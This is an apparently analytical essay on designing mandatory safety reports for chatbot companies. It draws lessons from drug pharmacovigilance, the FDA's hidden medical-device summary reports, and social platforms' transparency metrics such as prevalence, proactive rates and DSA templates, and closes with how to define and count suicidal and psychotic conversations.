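The EMA states that companies should not use periodic reports to give first notice of important new safety information. Under the US regulation, a company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning about any case that is both serious and unexpected. It must then investigate the case and send any new information within another 15 days.

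"Serious" covers death, immediate danger to life, admission to hospital, lasting disability, birth defects, and other events that may need treatment to prevent one of these. "Unexpected" means the drug's label does not list the reaction, or lists only a milder or less specific version. In EMA's example, the first case of agranulocytosis would be unexpected if the label mentioned only neutropenia. Once the label includes agranulocytosis, later cases can wait for the periodic report.

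Under the European rules for a yearly report, a case from the first day of the period might not reach regulators for 435 days if there were no faster way to report it.

Chatbots have no label of this kind, so a law would have to say which cases are urgent. It could require companies to keep a public list of known risks and treat everything else as unexpected. But once a company had listed suicide as a known risk, it could wait until its next periodic report to disclose any further suicides. It would be safer to require fast reporting of every death, at least.

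### How often the reports lead to action

*The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 reports on biopharmaceuticals, which are drugs made with biotechnology, such as antibodies and hormones. Companies submitted the reports in the EU between July 2008 and June 2010.

Regulators concluded in 26 cases (37%) that the drug's product information needed a safety change. In one case, the company also had to write to healthcare professionals. Leaving aside two drugs already suspended, no assessment found that a drug's risks outweighed its benefits, and the drugs stayed on the market.

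Drugs more than ten years old needed a change after 15% of reports, compared with 46% of reports on newer drugs. The share was highest, at 54%, for drugs between five and ten years old. That group had only 26 reports, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that important findings can emerge well after a drug's first few years.

Few of the safety concerns in these reports lead quickly to a label change. Ebbers and colleagues followed 106 new potential safety concerns into the next report on the same drug. Seven led to a change in the product information, about half needed more follow-up, and 31 needed none. They found no mention of another 11. The study covered only two years, so some of the open concerns may have led to changes later.

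These results don't show how many label changes would have happened without periodic reports, since regulators also learn about risks from urgent cases and new studies. Still, more than one report in three led to a concrete change, which is a good result for a routine document. The reports also take a lot of work, with a median length of 396 pages, or 69 without the detailed case listings, and a maximum of 30,901.

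### The cases nobody reports

Many of the numbers in a drug safety report start with a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a reaction and reports it, but most reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported.

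The middle half of the under-reporting estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 100 reports of a reaction could mean about 560 to 5,000 actual cases. Under-reporting was somewhat lower for serious reactions, but the median was still 85% in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. A later review by García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still describes under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary reporting.

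Trends in the number of reports are also unreliable. If a news story prompts doctors to report 12% of cases when they used to report 6%, the number of reports doubles even if no more patients were harmed. Case reports are good for discovering that a drug can cause a particular injury, but poor for measuring how often it does.

### How summary reports hid faulty medical devices

The FDA also collects reports about medical devices, and its experience with them is a warning to anyone designing a summary report. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, said in the Kaiser Health News article *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that the agency used to receive thousands of reports a month and had about 15 staff to review them. Many were nearly identical, so the FDA began letting some manufacturers report well-known problems in a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year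 or year instead of individually.

This "alternative summary reporting" was a reasonable way to save effort, and it let reviewers look for sudden increases. But the spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, the public database that doctors and engineers use to check a device's record. The list of exempt devices was public at first, according to Kessler, but by 2019 the FDA would not release a complete one. Robert Califf, the agency's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

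Surgical staplers, for example, cut and seal tissue during operations, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, searched the public database and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

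After the investigation appeared in March 2019, the FDA closed the programme. Jeff Shuren, the head of its device centre, announced this in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. The agency also published the hidden reports from 1999 to 2019 (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*).

The files contained 5.7 million incidents. Kaiser Health News, in *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*, counted 2.4 million involving blood glucose meters and 2.1 million involving dental implants. An FDA spokesman pointed out that about 10% of Americans have diabetes and that most of them use such devices several times a day. That is a fair reply, and it shows why incident counts should be compared with how much a device is used. It is harder to excuse the 59 deaths that manufacturers should never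 have put in the summaries. Only eight of those entries appeared to have been revised in later filings.

The figures also jumped when the rules changed. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption. Anyone who looked only at the public database would have thought the staples had suddenly become dangerous.

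Chatbot companies would have to report summaries, because nobody could read millions of sensitive conversations one by one. Summary reporting went wrong for medical devices because the summaries were secret and the public database looked complete without them. Publishing the totals, along with a list of everything they leave out, would avoid this problem. The successor programme for devices doesn't fully avoid it. More than 5,600 types of device are eligible, and a summary of 156 injuries can appear in the public database as a single report with a note attached.

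### What chatbot companies know and what they don't

Drug companies rely on doctors to report reactions and can't find unreported ones in their own files. A chatbot company has its users' conversations, so it can estimate its distress rate and failure rate directly from a random sample. Its classifier will miss some cases, but clinicians can estimate how many by checking a sample of the conversations it didn't flag.

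Chatbot companies also have much better data on exposure. They can count messages and hours of use, while a drug company may have to estimate exposure from sales. The number of users is less certain because one person can have several accounts, but that is a small problem compared with estimating the number of patients from the tonnes of a drug sold.

Chatbot companies lose this advantage when they try to count outcomes. When someone stops writing after a conversation about suicide, they may have called a friend, gone to sleep or attempted suicide, and the company usually can't tell which. It may find out much later from a complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper. Doctors routinely ask patients what medicines they take, but few will think to ask about chatbots. A chatbot company's outcome count could therefore miss an even larger share of cases than drug reporting does.

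To close this gap, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, call for psychiatric assessments to include a "technological history" and for surveillance of AI products after release. They also argue that recognising AI-associated psychosis as a distinct condition could help regulators such as the MHRA, which oversees medicines in Britain, start logging mental health harms as they log drug side effects.

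A shared definition would make reports from different hospitals easier to add up, but Au Yeung and colleagues give good reasons for caution, including that most of the evidence is anecdotal and that the label "AI psychosis" implies an unproven cause. Reporting can start before psychiatrists settle these questions. American drug companies must record any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". A chatbot scheme could likewise require companies to log a hospital admission for psychosis after heavy chatbot use, without calling it a new disease or blaming the chatbot.

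Other parts of the American rule would transfer almost unchanged. Companies must review information from any source, identify patients by code, and keep their records, including raw data, for ten years. Under the rule, a report is also not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm. A similar provision would remove one of the better arguments against reporting for a chatbot company facing lawsuits, although plaintiffs would presumably still try to use the figures.

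### A product that keeps changing

Drug safety reports can accumulate evidence for decades because the active substance stays the same, but a chatbot can change within weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 that were seven weeks apart and estimated that their failure rates differed greatly.

An average over several model versions can hide how often the current one fails. Suppose a company runs a model with a 10% failure rate for two months and then one with a 3.5% rate for four. If traffic is steady, its six-monthly report will show 5.7%, which is neither model's rate. If the 3.5% model ran for the first two months and the 10% model for the next four, the average would be 7.8%, and it wouldn't show that the current model was the worse one. Chatbot companies would therefore need to break their figures down by model version and give the dates when each was in use.

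Cumulative failure rates are not very useful for a chatbot, since most of the data would describe models the company has retired. Cumulative outcome counts are still useful, because a death belongs in the record whichever model was involved, even if the company learns about it two years later.

The list of safety signals suits a fast-changing product better than any other part of the drug report. A chatbot company could use it to disclose a problem before anyone has worked out how often it happens, such as a model that tends to go along with delusions in very long conversations. The date the company learned of the problem would be especially valuable, because it could expose a delay that OpenAI's distress rates and test scores could not. Readers would see, for instance, if the company learned of the problem in March and did nothing until November.

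### No approved use to weigh the risk against

Regulators approve a drug when they conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular condition. Each later report checks whether this is still true. Nobody has made such a judgement about a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for homework, programming, companionship and much else.

If a company could count all of these benefits, the exercise would be worthless. Every report would reach the same conclusion, because a small convenience for a billion people can be made to outweigh almost any number of deaths. It would be better to compare how people in crisis do with the chatbot and how they would do with whatever help they would otherwise have had. EMA similarly requires drug companies to describe the alternatives to a drug, including no treatment. For someone alone at night, the alternative to a chatbot might be a crisis line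 or nothing at all. But this comparison would take a proper study, which a company could hardly repeat for every report.

Legislators could leave a formal evaluation of benefits out of chatbot reports. The drug reports that the ICH standardised in 1996 focused on new safety information and patient exposure, and a formal evaluation of benefits was added only in the revision EMA adopted in 2012. Regulators evidently found the earlier version useful enough to keep requiring it for 16 years.

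### Nobody whose job is to read it

The most serious gap is that no regulator is responsible for assessing a chatbot company's report. European law requires the authorities to assess drug safety reports. In 66% of the assessments that Ebbers and colleagues studied, the assessors asked the company to present its data differently or fix a quality problem. The problems included missing estimates of exposure and tables that disagreed with the text. These drug companies had years of practice and a detailed guideline. Chatbot companies would have neither at first, so their early reports would probably be worse, and a law that only required publication would leave the mistakes uncorrected.

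An assessor can also demand more information. For example, if a company reports a rise in suicidal conversations among teenagers, the assessor can demand a breakdown by age or a review of individual cases, and check for it in the next report. Journalists and researchers can request the same information, but the company doesn't have to provide it.

The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval, which takes it off the market, if the company fails to submit its reports. Chatbots have no approval to withdraw, so a law would need another penalty, such as fines big enough to matter to large AI companies.

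Chatbot reports could improve on drug safety reports by being public. Drug safety reports go to regulators and contain commercial secrets. Ebbers and colleagues got access to them through the Dutch medicines regulator, but had to keep the contents confidential and publish only combined results. If chatbot companies sent their figures only to a government office, they would technically comply with a reporting requirement without giving outsiders the comparison that Steven Adler asked for in 2025. Publishing the full report would let anyone look for errors in time for the company to correct them before the next report.

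## What social platforms' regular reports have shown and hidden

In 2010, Google began publishing regular reports on how often governments asked it for user data or told it to remove content. Twitter and Facebook followed in 2012 and 2013. These early reports mostly reflected on governments rather than on the companies. In spring 2018, YouTube and Facebook began reporting on harmful material on their own services.

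Facebook's first Community Standards Enforcement Report, in May 2018, covered six types of content. By the end of 2021, the reports covered 14 on Facebook and 12 on Instagram, according to *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) by Meta, the company called Facebook until October 2021. No law required these reports, so they show what a company can measure when it tries and how it chooses what to report when it is free to decide.

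### Counting views instead of removals

The number of posts removed is the easiest figure for a platform to publish, but it is hard to interpret. It can rise when users post more harmful content, when the platform gets better at finding it, or when the rules become stricter. It also gives a post that nobody saw the same weight as one that went viral. Meta argued in *Hard Questions* (2018) that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in thirty minutes.

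Facebook therefore made prevalence its main measure. Prevalence is the share of all content views that went to content that broke the platform's rules. To estimate it, Meta samples views from across Facebook or Instagram. At least two people check each sampled item against the rules, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta then divides its estimate of violating views by its estimate of total views.

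Suppose the company samples 100,000 views at random and reviewers find 50 violations. The estimated prevalence is 0.05%, or one view in 2,000. The margin of error is about 14 violations either way, so the true prevalence is probably between 0.036% and 0.064%.

The sample includes views of posts that the platform's detection systems never flagged, which is the method's main advantage. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gives four reasons why people see harmful content: the platform finds it too late, takes time to review it, wrongly decides to leave it up, or never finds it. Prevalence covers all four, including the last two, which a removal count leaves out.

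YouTube adopted a similar measure, the violative view rate, in 2021. It estimated that videos that broke its rules received 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020, down more than 70% from three years earlier.

The method has limits even when a company applies it honestly. Meta's samples cover the parts of its services that account for more than 90% of views, but not every language. The company also writes the rules that reviewers apply, so it can lower the prevalence it reports by permitting more content.

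### Suicide and self-injury content

Of the figures that platforms publish, Instagram's on suicide and self-injury are the closest to the series that chatbot companies might publish. Meta (2020) compiled the first five quarters, and the last row comes from the management report.

| Quarter | Items Instagram acted on | Share it found before anyone reported them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2019 | 835,000 | nearly 78% |
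| July–September 2019 | 845,000 | over 79% |
| October–December 2019 | 897,000 | over 83% |
| January–March 2020 | 1.3 million | nearly 90% |
| April–June 2020 | 275,000 | nearly 94% |
| October–December 2021 | 7.8 million | 98.4% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of items fell by 79% because COVID-19 disrupted content review. The share in the right-hand column, called the proactive rate, rose to its highest level so far, even though the number of items Instagram's own systems found fell from roughly 1.2 million to 260,000.

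Meta also estimated that suicide and self-injury content made up "at most" 0.05% of views on both Facebook and Instagram at the end of 2021. Meta gives an upper limit for types of content too rare to estimate well. An upper limit can hide both rises and falls in prevalence. For example, if prevalence rose from 0.01% to 0.04%, Meta could still truthfully publish "at most 0.05%".

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, describes prevalence as steady in most areas. The two exceptions are nudity and violent content, so Meta reported no notable change for suicide. But the suicide category now explicitly includes eating disorders, which the 2021 report's label did not mention, so readers can't be sure that the old and new figures describe the same content.

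Snap, the maker of Snapchat, says it received 86,004 reports about self-harm and suicide in the United States in the second half of 2025 and took 15,900 enforcement actions against 14,212 accounts. These counts have no denominator, so they can't be compared with Meta's share of views.

Neither company's figures can be compared with OpenAI's estimate, although it is also 0.05%. Meta's figure is the share of views that went to content that breaks its rules, such as posts encouraging suicide. Meta allows people to discuss their own suicidal feelings. OpenAI's figure is the share of messages that contain signs of suicidal thinking. Those messages break no rule, and the company should want users to feel able to send them.

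### What an average leaves out

Meta has compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The comparison is only partly helpful because people on the same street breathe similar air, whereas a recommendation algorithm gives each user a different feed, and violating posts are not spread evenly across feeds. If they were, a teenager who sees 300 posts a day would see about one violating post a week at a prevalence of 0.05%.

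Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about self-harm. According to evidence at her inquest, she saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which 2,100 (about 13%) concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. Some of those posts may not have broken Instagram's rules, and people engage with only a fraction of what they see, so 13% is not a prevalence figure. But her case shows that a vulnerable user's experience can be far from the average.

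During the inquest, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2022) that Instagram had found 98.4% of the suicide and self-harm content it acted on before anyone reported it. The figure was presumably correct, but it did not measure how much such content Instagram had missed, or what its algorithm had shown a girl in distress five years earlier.

A survey can show how many people encounter something, which a share of views cannot. In a 2021 survey of Instagram users, about 8% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had seen someone on the platform harm themselves or threaten to, according to Shepparton News. The figure became public in 2026 through a court filing. Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that the company does not share survey results "in general" and called self-reported surveys "notoriously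 problematic". Teenagers may indeed misremember or count things that reviewers would not, but that is a reason to publish the survey beside the prevalence estimate rather than withhold it.

### How a 97% success rate can leave most harm untouched

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech is the best-known example of an accurate figure that misled people. It rose from an initial 23.6% to more than 97% by 2021, and many readers took this to mean that Facebook caught 97% of hate speech.

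In autumn 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. In one of them, employees estimated that Facebook might be acting on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. That estimate is compatible with a proactive rate of 97%, because the proactive rate is the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found itself. Suppose users post 100,000 pieces of hate speech and Facebook removes 4,000, of which it found 3,880 itself and learned of 120 from users. Facebook found 97% of what it removed, but it removed only 4% of the hate speech posted.

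Facebook's head of integrity, Guy Rosen, rejected the accusation that the company had misrepresented its progress. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that people should judge the company by prevalence, which had fallen to 0.05%, and pointed out that Facebook also limits the spread of posts it isn't confident enough to remove.

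This is a decent defence. Facebook had been publishing the better measure alongside the worse one, and removals are not the only way to reduce harm. But Rosen did not give the internal estimate or explain why it was wrong. The company also kept citing the proactive rate when it was under pressure, including at the Russell inquest a year later.

A chatbot company could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose its classifier flags 10,000 conversations as suicidal, and the chatbot gives a crisis referral in 9,800 of them. The company might naturally report that it directs 98% of at-risk users to help. If the classifier missed another 40,000 suicidal conversations and none of those got a referral, the real figure would be under 20%.

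Meta's figures on wrongful removals show how much the choice of denominator matters. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeated an earlier finding that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced in a quarter. For scale, 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. By mid-2026, Meta also reported that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. This second rate is much more useful to a user whose post has just disappeared.

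### The quarter Facebook kept back

On 18 August 2021, Facebook published its first report on the most widely viewed content in the United States, covering April to June. The list was fairly harmless. Two days later, The New York Times reported that the company had prepared a report for January to March and shelved it. The most viewed link that quarter, with nearly 54 million views, was a news article about a doctor in Florida who had died after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook released the earlier report the next day. A spokesman said the company had wanted to fix some things first because it knew the report would attract attention.

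Nothing in the published report was false, but readers didn't know that it was the second one until someone told the newspaper.

Companies that have committed to regular reports do publish bad results. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta disclosed that violent and graphic content on Facebook had risen by a third in six months, from about 0.15% to 0.20% of views, and blamed world events. Meta also continues to publish its *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), with data for every quarter, so a skipped quarter would be much more noticeable now.

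### Series that stopped or changed

Twitter is the clearest case of a company that stopped reporting. It had published transparency reports twice a year for a decade when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In April 2023, it released a short blog post with a few figures for the first half of 2022. Its next full report, published in September 2024, covered the first half of that year. By then, the company, now called X, had rewritten some of its rules. It reported suspending about 2,400 accounts for hateful conduct, compared with about 105,000 in the second half of 2021. Without full reports for the two years in between, outsiders could not tell how much of this fall came from changes in users' behaviour, new rules or weaker enforcement.

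Meta never stopped reporting, but its figures have become harder to interpret. In January 2025, it ended proactive enforcement of all but its most serious policies. The number of Facebook posts it acted on for hateful content then fell to 3.4 million in a quarter, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The figure had been 17.4 million in the last quarter of 2021. A reader who saw only the count might have concluded that hateful content was becoming less common on Facebook.

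Estimated prevalence can also change because of how it is measured. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. In the same update, it announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. In its next report, Meta credited AI with reducing nudity on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement. Outsiders have no good way to check how much of that fall came from enforcement rather than the new way of measuring.

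Meta also moved from quarterly to half-yearly publication in 2026, to match the timetable of European law, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The company still breaks its data down by quarter, so readers wait longer for the figures but lose little detail. But Meta used to publish more often than the law required and now publishes only as often as it must, which legislators presumably didn't intend.

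### Germany's missing complaints

Germany was the first large country to require regular reports from social platforms by law. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) made big platforms handle complaints about illegal content quickly and report on them every six months. For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported about 265,000 complaints, YouTube about 215,000, and Facebook 886.

Facebook reported far fewer NetzDG complaints than its rivals because it had put the complaint form where few users would find it, separate from the ordinary button for reporting a post, and left complaints made through that button out of the count. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company 2 million euros for publishing an incomplete report.

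The fine was small for Facebook, but an official had read the report, compared it with others and acted on the discrepancy. The official could make the comparison because several companies had to report on the same thing for the same six months. The case also shows that a company can raise or lower the number of complaints by making it easier or harder to complain. If a law required chatbot companies to report only the number of complaints about self-harm, the company whose complaint form was hardest to use would look safest.

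### What Europe's templates standardise

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) went much further. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish reports every six months. The reports must cover orders from authorities, complaints from users, the company's own moderation decisions, the error rates of its automated systems, and the number of moderators for each EU language.

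In the first reports, companies chose their own categories and layouts, so a figure in one company's report often had no equivalent in another's. In November 2024, the European Commission adopted common templates. Companies had to collect data in the new format from July 2025, and the first reports to use it were due in early 2026.

The DSA also requires platforms to send the reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, which researchers have used more than the reports. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues examined the 353 million entries that eight large platforms submitted in the first 100 days and found that platforms had filled in the same fields very differently, with X's entries the least consistent. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, analysed more than 12 million decisions that six platforms made about suicide and self-harm content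 between September 2023 and April 2024. It found pronounced deficiencies and inconsistencies in how the platforms had responded to this content.

The foundation could do this only because the law required rival companies to publish the same kind of record. But even a complete record of decisions leaves out content that a platform missed, so a platform that reports few decisions may have little harmful content or may not be looking for it.

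The six-monthly reports have the same weakness. In August 2025, before the new templates took effect, Meta (2025) listed 1,965 orders from EU authorities concerning Facebook, and Meta listed 680 concerning Instagram. The number about suicide and self-injury was zero for both. Instagram had acted on 7.8 million such items worldwide in one quarter of 2021, so the zeros clearly don't mean that the problem had gone away. They mean that no authority had sent an order in that category. (Facebook's figures also had a gap of their own, since a logging error had left 47 orders without a category.)

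The templates make platforms' numbers comparable, but most of these numbers were never good measures of harm. The templates don't require platforms to report prevalence, which Meta still publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing.

Singapore's system has a similar flaw. Under its online safety code, designated platforms must submit a yearly report on the regulator's template, and the regulator publishes the reports. Meta's *2024-2025 Annual Online Safety Report for Facebook* (2025) opens with long lists of safety tools and partnerships. Its figures for Singapore count only content "created in Singapore" that Meta acted on. They exclude a post encouraging self-harm written in another country, even if a teenager in Singapore sees it.

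Mandatory reports are more dependable than voluntary ones because companies must keep publishing them. X, for example, had to publish a DSA report on its European moderation in autumn 2023, during the gap in its worldwide reports.

### Reports that users never find

Even good figures do little for users who don't know about them. In August 2026, a judge in New Mexico ruled that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. A jury had already found that Meta misled young users about risks and set penalties of $375 million. According to CBS News, the jury weighed several allegations, including that Meta had failed to disclose how common content about teen suicide was.

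In New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge found that Meta's enforcement reports were not enough to inform the public of the risks to young people. The reports were also hard to find, with no direct link from Meta's home page or sign-up screens. The judge ordered Meta to show users in New Mexico a banner linking to its safety information and transparency pages, once a month for adults and once a week for under-18s.

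The court also relied on an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports measure Meta's "own ability to detect problems" and not how common those problems are. His criticism is right about removals and the proactive rate but too harsh on prevalence, which Meta estimates from samples that don't depend on its detection systems. The stronger objection to the prevalence figures is that they are worldwide averages across all ages, so parents can't use them to judge what a 14-year-old is likely to see.

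### What chatbot companies already publish on a schedule

Chatbot companies have copied parts of this practice. Every six months, OpenAI publishes figures on governments' requests for user data and on its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material. Anthropic regularly publishes similar counts, along with the number of accounts it bans. American law requires companies to report suspected abuse material to NCMEC when they find it, but they publish the totals by choice.

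The growth in OpenAI's child safety reporting looks very different depending on what is counted. The company sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. The number of pieces of content in those reports rose from 3,252 to 74,559, about 23 times as many. The average report covered more than three items in 2024 and about one in 2025, so the company had evidently changed how it grouped them. It had also gained users, let them upload more images, and expanded its capacity to review material. An outsider can't tell from these figures whether abuse of ChatGPT had become more common per user.

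More reports aren't necessarily more useful, either. Meta's services sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. In the New Mexico case, the commander of the state's unit on internet crimes against children testified that most of the reports his unit received from Meta were "junk tips". If companies were judged only by the number of reports they send, they would have a reason to send more, even if the reports weren't useful.

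OpenAI's regular child safety reports show that the company can collect figures on a sensitive subject and publish them on schedule, even though they could lead to bad press. It has not put the rates of distress among its users on the same schedule.

### ChatGPT under the DSA

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it in the DSA's strictest tier. It was the first generative AI service in that tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

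PPC Land puts the compliance deadline at the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, puts it in January 2027. The DSA allows a company four months from notification to comply, then two more to publish its first transparency report. OpenAI should therefore have to publish its first by about early March 2027, and another at least every six months after that.

That report need not contain any of the figures OpenAI released in October 2025. The DSA's reporting rules deal mainly with content that is illegal or breaks a company's terms. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) also gave removing illegal content as its example of the new duties. A message from a suicidal user isn't illegal and normally doesn't break the company's terms. If ChatGPT answers it badly, there may be no order, complaint or removal to count. OpenAI could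 therefore complete the report correctly without disclosing how many users are in distress.

The DSA's risk assessments are more promising. Each year, the largest services must assess whether they pose serious risks to users' mental well-being, explain what they are doing about those risks, and publish the results after an outside audit. A distress rate and a failure rate would fit in such an assessment, but the law doesn't list the figures it must contain, and companies can remove confidential information before publication. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be settled only as the Commission supervises OpenAI. Whether to ask for these figures could be one of them.

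### Writing the duty for chatbots

A chatbot law should specify a metric that includes the cases a company missed. A failure rate based only on conversations that the company's classifier flagged would leave those cases out, as the proactive rate does, so the sample has to come from all conversations.

The New Mexico judgment orders Meta to report its "rates of detection" of new child sexual abuse material at least once a year, and to improve on its starting rate by at least 5% by the end of the period the order covers. But the paragraph that imposes the duty doesn't include a method for calculating the rate. Meta would have to estimate how much material it fails to detect or exclude that material from the denominator. The 5% could also be relative or in percentage points, so a starting rate of 60% might have to rise to 63% or to 65%.

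Common templates should come after that choice, because they make a bad metric harder to replace. A template would need to specify each figure's categories, period, denominator and age groups, and should separate a small set of numbers from the company's description of its safety features. Regulators could have avoided the problems in the first years of DSA reports by settling this before the first deadline.

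A company must also be unable to stop reporting by choice. A law can ensure this by penalizing incomplete reports as well as missing ones, since Facebook's German report arrived on time but was incomplete. If legislators want quarterly breakdowns, the law should require them, because companies may not keep volunteering more than the minimum.

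## Choosing what to count and estimating it

Researchers still rely on the 0.15% rate of suicidal planning that OpenAI published in October 2025. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people with mental health problems who turn to chatbots for support, cites it to show how large the problem is. The rate depends on what OpenAI counted as a case, whether it counted people or messages, over what period, and how many mistakes its classifier made. If a reporting law doesn't specify how to count, each company will choose its own method.

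### What counts as a case

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a count can depend on the definition used. The researchers ran a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations and found 1,317 (0.21%) in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, and 30,394 (4.90%) that touched on mental health at all. The broader definition gave a rate 23 times as high.

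For suicide, possible definitions range from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with a date. The US government's yearly survey of drug use and health gives some idea of how many people each definition would cover. In the 2025 survey, 5.3% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide, 1.8% reported making a plan and 0.9% reported an attempt (SAMHSA, 2026). A definition that includes serious thoughts would cover about three times as many adults as one limited to plans.

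A vaguer question produces an even higher count. For *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) recruited adults online to try a mental health chatbot called Sona. They asked 624 of them about recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and 81 (13%) reported such thoughts. Counselors were able to ask 22 of the 81 more specific questions. Seven reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, and none was thinking of killing themselves at that moment. Depending on the question, the number of these 22 people counted as suicidal would be 22, seven or zero.

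A report should give one figure for explicit suicidal planning or intent and another for any suicidal thoughts. The first figure covers cases closer to an emergency, but it leaves out people who only hint at suicide, for example by giving away their possessions.

Psychosis is harder to define. OpenAI's guide to sensitive conversations covers psychosis and mania but also "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions". The company did not say whether someone with a single odd belief could be among the 0.07% of users with possible signs of an emergency. Clinicians often disagree about such cases. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinically experienced raters read 185 accounts of harm that people linked to chatbots. They agreed 71% of the time on whether an account described delusions, compared with 97% for suicidal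 thoughts and 100% for deaths by suicide.

Examples of borderline cases help more than a longer definition. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 28 categories in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* up to 12 positive and negative examples, with reasons. They revised the wording over three rounds, partly to separate real statements from role-play. A chatbot law would need something similar, since a novelist's dialogue about suicide can look much like a user's disclosure of their own suicidal thoughts.

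A regulator should write the definitions with clinicians, and every company should use them, because a company that writes its own can narrow them when its numbers look bad. McBain and colleagues suggest three tiers of conversations: crisis or high-risk, clinically framed, and broader emotional. The crisis tier is the most important for a safety report because a bad reply can do the most damage there.

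### Users, conversations or messages

OpenAI reported shares of users and messages, while Anthropic reports shares of conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages across five conversations in a week, and two of them each send one message about a suicide plan. Those two messages could be reported as 0.2% of users, 0.04% of conversations or 0.01% of messages.

The next week, one of the two writes about the plan in all 20 messages. The share of users stays at 0.2%, but the share of conversations triples and the share of messages rises about tenfold. A reader who saw only the message rate would think the problem had become far more common, when one person had written about it much more.

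The best main figure for distress is the share of users who show it, because this counts each person once, however much they write. A failure rate should count replies, since one dangerous reply matters even if 19 others were good.

### Weeks and years

Because the same person can show signs in more than one week, a weekly rate of 0.15% could correspond to a yearly rate between 0.15% and 7.8%. If the user base is constant, the yearly rate is 7.8% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs. An average of four weeks gives a yearly rate of just under 2%, and an average of 13 weeks gives 0.6%.

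There is a little evidence on how long such thoughts last. Glasner and colleagues repeated their questionnaire after 30 days, and about half of those who had reported such thoughts at the start still did (25 of 47 in one group and 38 of 83 in another). This makes both extremes unlikely. The average is still uncertain because many participants dropped out and a questionnaire answer is different from a message to ChatGPT.

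Companies can count the distinct users who show signs of harm during the whole reporting period instead of guessing the number. This requires keeping a very sensitive label on those users' accounts for months. Companies could reduce the privacy risk by following a random sample of accounts and deleting the labels once they have the total.

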